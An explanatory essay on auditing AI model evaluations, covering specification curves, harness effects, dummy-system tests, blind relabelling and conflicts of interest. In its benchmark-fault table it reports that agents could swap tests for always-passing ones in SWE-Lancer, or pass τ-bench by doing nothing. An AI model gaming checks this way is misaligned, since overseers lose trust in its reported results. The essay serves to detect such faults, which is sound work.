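| Choice | Setting | Who chose it | Reasonable alternative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition of sepsis | Sepsis-3 | The model's vendor | Adult Sepsis Event |
| Unit of analysis | Highest score per stay | The hospital's analyst | Every prediction |
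| Time window | 6 hours | Nobody changed the sample file | 24 hours |
| Early alerts in patients with sepsis | Ignored | The software's maker | Count them as false |

The time window and the treatment of early alerts deserve the most attention here, because nobody at the hospital decided on them.

The list is longer for AI agents because they work through a harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out that somebody must decide how the harness builds prompts, reads answers, retries after errors and stops. Adding one search helper reversed the ranking of two models, MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, one model's score varied by nearly 48 percentage points between harnesses, while papers often present gains of 2 to 4 points as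 progress.

An auditor can't compile this list from published reports alone. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) had AI agents examine 324 finance papers. The typical paper involved 26 choices, and 42% of the choices that the agents considered most threatening to the result went undiscussed.

The auditor should also read the code. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) describes MedAgentBench, which tests AI agents on simulated medical records. When an agent tries to change a record, the benchmark reports success, but no code makes the change. The grader then marks the agent's message, not the record. The benchmark's makers disclosed this simplification in their paper, but a hospital manager who saw only the score would probably assume that the agent had updated some records.

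### Rerun the evaluation under all reasonable alternatives

The next step is to run every combination of the reasonable alternatives. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson proposed this in *Specification Curve* (2015) for research in which the choices are at once "defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". Researchers list all the reasonable versions of an analysis, plot the results from lowest to highest, and test whether they could, as a whole, be due to chance. The plot is called a specification curve, and many researchers call the method a multiverse analysis.

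Suppose a vendor reports an AUROC of 0.86 for its sepsis model. The auditor finds two reasonable definitions of sepsis, two units and two time windows, which make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The scores are invented:

| | 6-hour window | 24-hour window |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3, per stay | 0.86 (published) | 0.83 |
| Adult Sepsis Event, per stay | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis-3, per prediction | 0.77 | 0.74 |
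| Adult Sepsis Event, per prediction | 0.73 | 0.70 |

The published version is the most flattering of the eight. An impartial tester who picked a version at random would do this one time in eight. If the same thing happens with three unrelated products, the chance is 1/8 × 1/8 × 1/8, or one in 512. These odds rest on four assumptions:

- All eight versions are equally defensible, so an impartial tester was equally likely to choose any of them.
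- No two versions tie for the top score.
- The vendor made the choices separately for each product.
- The auditor fixed the list of alternatives before seeing any scores, and didn't pick these products because their scores looked suspicious.

It is often doubtful that the versions are equally defensible. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) examines when options are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the rest. Clinical researchers usually count per stay, so an honest vendor might never have considered counting per prediction. Excluding that option leaves four versions and changes the odds to 1 in 4 for one product and 1 in 64 for three.

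Vendors also tend to reuse their procedures. If the vendor chose its settings once and applied them to all three products, the auditor has observed only one choice, and the odds go back to one in eight.

The more vendors an auditor checks, the more likely it is that one will look biased by chance. Among 100 impartial vendors with three products each, there is about an 18% chance that at least one will have published versions that all rank first.

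Even when the assumptions hold, the probability that the vendor is innocent isn't one in 512, because it also depends on how many vendors publish selectively. Suppose one vendor in five always publishes its most flattering version, and the others choose at random. One top result then raises the probability that a vendor is in the first group from 20% to 67%, and three raise it to 99%. A vendor could also escape this test by publishing its second-best version. The auditor should therefore report how far the published score is above the median. In the example, the difference is 0.08.

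*There Is No Neutral Harness* (Parupudi, 2026) tested whether a ranking of models depends on the evaluation set-up. Twelve openly available models answered 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 set-ups, which differed in the order of the options, the wording and how the software read the model's choice. Four models came first at least once. Gemma4-31b won under 16 set-ups and Qwen3-14b under eight, usually by large margins. Changing only the option labels, from letters to digits, switched the winner from Gemma to Qwen.

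Llama3.3-70b and Mixtral-8x7b each came first in one of the 26 versions, by one question and three questions respectively. Mixtral's maker could therefore have published a defensible ranking with its model on top, although the model came eleventh under the standard set-up. A curve covering all 26 versions would have shown readers that it came first in only one. The models tested were fairly small, so the rankings of the leading models may be more stable.

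A curve can also show which findings depend on how the data are analysed. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether putting a model inside a larger system changes its scores on safety benchmarks. Systems that split each question into parts lowered the average score in all 18 versions of the main analysis. Systems in which a second agent criticises the first one's answer lowered the score by 0.8 percentage points in the main analysis, but 74% of a wider set of 384 versions showed a significant improvement. A company selling such a system could have honestly published one of those favourable versions.

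*One Model Many Scores* (2023) examines a model that predicts who has public health insurance, and warns that someone could make a discriminatory model look fair just by changing how they evaluate it.

Auditors shouldn't demand that every version agree. In Gao and Xiao's study, an average of 68% of the versions kept the direction of the published result, but only 25% kept the direction and also met a loose standard of statistical significance. For some papers the agents had to use different data than the original authors did, which may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and Xiao also note that a true effect can disappear when an alternative adds noise, and that researchers who must pass every check may report only the checks they pass. Among the papers where any choice mattered, the definition of the outcome was most often the most influential one.

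### Score systems of known quality

An auditor can test the tool by submitting one system that does nothing and another that gives every correct answer. The first should score zero, and the second should get full marks.

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes such tests in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. The first is task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. The second is outcome validity, which means that the benchmark reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. The third is reporting, which includes whether the makers publish their code and admit known weaknesses.

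Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity, seven had faults in outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in reporting. The errors could be very large:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-Lancer (coding) | An agent can replace the tests with one that always passes | Up to 100% without solving any task |
| τ-bench (customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | 38% on airline tasks |
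| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | The tests leave out many kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (using websites) | The grader accepts some empty or padded answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | Real websites changed after the benchmark came out | 28 points too low for one agent, in the browser section |

τ-bench includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It counts them as passed if the agent leaves the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned empty answers therefore scored 38% on the airline tasks, while one built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

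One partial repair is to rescale the results. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) sets the score for uninformative answers to 0 and the score for the correct answers to 1:

adjusted score = (score − uninformative score) ÷ (perfect score − uninformative score)

On the airline tasks, an agent that scored 60% would get (60 − 38) ÷ (100 − 38), or 35%. The GPT-4o agent would get −5%. Rescaling clearly shows when an agent does no better than an empty answer, but it doesn't show which of a better agent's successes were real.

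*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark that failed several of these tests. Its agents had to fetch data from an unreliable source. Claude and Kimi each scored 97.5, and a simple program with no language model scored 96.8, because the harness did the difficult work of retrying and removing duplicates. The grader gave 0.987 out of 1 to both a correct set of records and an invented one, and 0.648 to an empty file with orderly documentation.

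Hospitals can also test an evaluation tool with random numbers. A sepsis model that outputs random numbers should have an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the tool takes the highest of 8 hourly scores for each patient with sepsis, and the highest of 5 for each patient without it, because those patients go home sooner. The largest of 13 random numbers is equally likely to be any of them, so the patient with sepsis has the higher score 8 times in 13, for an AUROC of 0.62. If the patients without sepsis stayed for 86 hours instead, the AUROC would be 8/94, or about 0.09. Real models' scores change slowly from hour to hour, which makes the distortion smaller, but a hospital that ran this test would still know its direction.

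A hospital could also test the tool with a fake model that raises an alarm whenever a doctor orders a blood culture. If the fake scores well, the tool rewards copying doctors, the problem Kamran and colleagues found with version 1 of Epic's model.

Most of the faults in Zhu and colleagues' table look like ordinary mistakes, and the one in OSWorld lowers scores. Dummy systems are good at finding faults this crude, but they wouldn't reveal a judge model that slightly favors answers from models in its own family.

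### Relabel a random sample blind

So far the auditor has assumed that the tool's answer key is correct. To check it, qualified people relabel a random sample of cases. They shouldn't see the tool's verdict, which might sway them, or know which system produced each output.

When a condition is rare, a few wrong labels can greatly change a model's measured sensitivity. Suppose billing codes identify 50 patients with sepsis among 1,000, and the model flags 30 of them, for a sensitivity of 60%. Doctors who reread the records find 20 more patients with sepsis, none of whom the model flagged. Correcting those 20 labels, 2% of the total, lowers the model's sensitivity to 30 out of 70, or 43%.

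The auditor could easily miss those 20 patients. If the model flagged 95 of the patients without a code, the 20 are among the 855 who have neither a code nor a flag. A random sample of 100 of those records would contain two or three of the 20 on average, and about one sample in ten would contain none. It helps to draw larger samples from the groups where an error would change the result most.

Wrong answer keys also affect benchmarks. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that relabelled MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and found errors in 6.49% of the questions. If every error were a wrong answer key, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93.5%. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the faulty key.

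The danger is greater if a competitor's model wrote the key. Suppose 60 of 1,000 answers in the key are wrong because model A wrote them, and A repeats all 60 mistakes when it takes the test. Both A and its rival B answer 846 of the other 940 questions correctly, and B also gets 54 of the 60 right:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Really correct | 846 (84.6%) | 900 (90.0%) |
| Marked correct | 906 (90.6%) | about 848 (84.8%) |

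(B's marked total assumes that two of its wrong answers match the faulty key.) A appears to be about 6 points ahead when it is 5 points behind. An auditor who relabelled 200 questions would expect to find about 12 errors in the key, enough to notice the problem but too few to measure it well.

AI can do some of this work cheaply, but an AI auditor normally reads the answer key along with the task, so the audit isn't blind. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks, with the highest rates in safety and medicine (both 42%) and the lowest in mathematics (13%). People checked 56 of the major findings and fully confirmed 73%. If that rate held for every benchmark, about 19% of tasks would have a major fault, plus any that Claude missed.

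The audit probably missed quite a few faults. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had independently fixed 21 faults, and an earlier Claude model found 14 of them using recordings of agents attempting the tasks. Most of the larger audit lacked such recordings. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex tasks with five AI models costs less than $15, but that experts still need to review the findings.

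### Compare each maker's items with other makers'

A benchmark whose questions come from several sources lets an auditor test directly whether a model scores higher on questions it wrote. *SemVerBench* (Chen and Liu, 2026) tests whether language models understand the rules that software uses to decide which versions of a component are acceptable. Its 240 questions came in equal parts from four sources: official test suites, Claude, GPT and Gemini. Chen and Liu gave the three models the same instructions and discarded their suggested answers. They computed each correct answer with two separately written programs and kept a question only if the programs agreed.

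They then compared how each of six models did on the 60 questions from its own family and the 120 from the other two families:

| Model | Own family's questions | Other families' questions | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
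| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

None of the five advantages was statistically significant. The only significant difference was Gemini's, and Gemini did worse on its own questions.

This is weak evidence that authors have no advantage. For a model that gets about 80% right, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 points. If GPT-4.1 had a 10-point advantage, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. Reliably detecting a 5-point advantage would take around 750 questions from the model's own family and 1,500 from the others. Gemini's result could also be partly luck, since with six comparisons there is about an 11% chance that at least one would be that striking by chance.

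The differences also mix favouritism with difficulty, because Gemini may just have written the hardest questions. The published averages allow a rough correction. Suppose difficulty affects every model equally and nobody benefits from authorship. If C, G and E are the average scores on Claude's, GPT's and Gemini's questions, the three families' differences must cancel out:

(C − (G + E)/2) + (G − (C + E)/2) + (E − (C + G)/2) = 0

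The actual differences average about +3 for the Claude models and +8 for the GPT models, and Gemini's is −14. They add up to −3, or −1 point per family. The results therefore look much more like a difference in difficulty than an advantage for authors, although the margin of error is wide.

Chen and Liu's questions each have a single correct answer that a program can compute, so one company's preferences can have little effect on what counts as correct. A company's advantage on questions it wrote could be larger for office work or medical advice. For a benchmark that one company wrote alone, such as OpenAI's GDPval, an auditor would first have to commission similar tasks from that company's rivals.

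### Repeat the test on fresh items

An auditor can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty to find out whether a model did well because it had seen the original questions in training.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers, who worked at Scale AI, had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

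Most of the effort went into matching the difficulty. The writers saw three GSM8k problems and had to produce one with the same number of steps. The researchers then dropped problems until the sizes of the answers matched as well. They checked the result in three ways:

- People who saw four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones.
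- Two language models from before GSM8k's release, or trained only on older data, did about equally well on both sets.

Some models did up to 8% worse on the new problems, and several families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost every size. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which suggests they had partly memorised it. But even Phi-2, whose score dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so it hadn't only memorised answers.

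With about 1,200 problems in each set, chance alone could produce a gap of about 3 points, so a small drop in one model's score is weak evidence. It is more convincing if the whole model family shows the same drop.

The results are old, and today's models can easily solve school mathematics problems. Some newer benchmarks add questions regularly, such as LiveBench (2024), which does so every month according to *Benchmarking is Broken*. If a model does much worse on the new questions than on the old ones, it may have memorised the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

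Fresh questions can also leak once they are used. The researchers had to send GSM1k to AI companies to test their models, so they held back some problems in case the others leaked. New questions of the same kind also keep the original author's idea of what is worth testing. If a company's benchmark favours the work its models do best, a faithful copy will too.

### What audit tools leave out

For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), Victor Ojewale, Ryan Steed and colleagues interviewed 35 people who audit AI systems and surveyed several hundred tools. Many of the tools help auditors set standards and measure performance. The researchers found much less support for discovering harms or getting anyone to act on an audit's findings.

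The newer automated tools for checking benchmarks also concentrate on measurement, looking for broken tasks. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* lists several kinds of benchmark that its method doesn't yet cover, including those in which agents use websites or operating systems. It also warns that its severity ratings are uncalibrated, so a fault rated "major" may not be major. Even a task that works perfectly can be in a benchmark because it suits the company that chose it, and an auditor needs records of who chose the task and when to find that out.

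### Who checks the auditor

An audit can have its own conflict of interest if the auditor uses tools made by a company with a stake in the result. Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's model, running in Anthropic's software, to decide which benchmark tasks were faulty. Anthropic's models are ranked on some of those benchmarks, and removing the faulty tasks changes the rankings. The researchers don't report any favouritism, but someone who wanted to rule it out would have to repeat the audit with another company's model.

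Gringras had a similar conflict and handled it well. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the testing software and was one of the six models tested. Gringras disclosed this, registered the main analysis in advance and repeated it without Opus. The average drop for systems that split up questions shrank from 7.3 to 5.6 points but remained clear. Two much smaller effects were no longer statistically significant. Gringras still calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

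Reformers also have interests at stake. *Benchmarking is Broken* criticises existing benchmarks and proposes PeerBench, a platform its authors are building. A network of people would write secret tests and publish a digital fingerprint of each one beforehand, so that when they later reveal some of the tests, anyone can confirm that nobody altered them. This limits what any one tester can do, but somebody would still have to write the platform's rules and design its system for scoring testers' reputations. Even with the US government's face recognition tests, which Truong and colleagues treat as neutral, outsiders get only limited information about specific tasks.

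Testers with opposing interests make this regress less serious, though adding another auditor can't end it. In the earlier invented example of Bayes' rule, a maker's praise for its own product raised the chance that the product was good from 50% to 58%. If a rival's test is also favourable, the chance rises to 89%, mostly because rivals rarely praise each other. If the maker's test is favourable but the rival's is unfavourable, the chance returns to 50%.

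When two tests give different results, open data can settle the disagreement, because a third person can rerun both and see which choice of method caused it. This person doesn't have to be neutral as long as others can repeat the work.

The auditors' mistakes also need to be unrelated. Suppose each of three auditors has a 20% chance of missing a fault. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it less than 1% of the time. If they all rely on the same judge model and miss the fault whenever it does, the chance that all three miss it is still 20%. Three organisations with different funders could easily choose the same model, since a few companies supply most of the best ones.

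AI agents now make replication inexpensive enough for many auditors to do it. Gao and Xiao cite earlier teams that spent an average of 13 working days reproducing and checking each article, even with the original data and code. But a company can also use agents to run 50 audits of its own tool and publish only the most favorable one. Registering an audit in advance, as Gringras did, makes this harder to hide.

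Auditors can also read some of the raw answers, which requires no special tool. While testing commercial agent software, Gringras compared individual answers with their scores and found that a bug in the scoring code had created a false gap of 48 percentage points.
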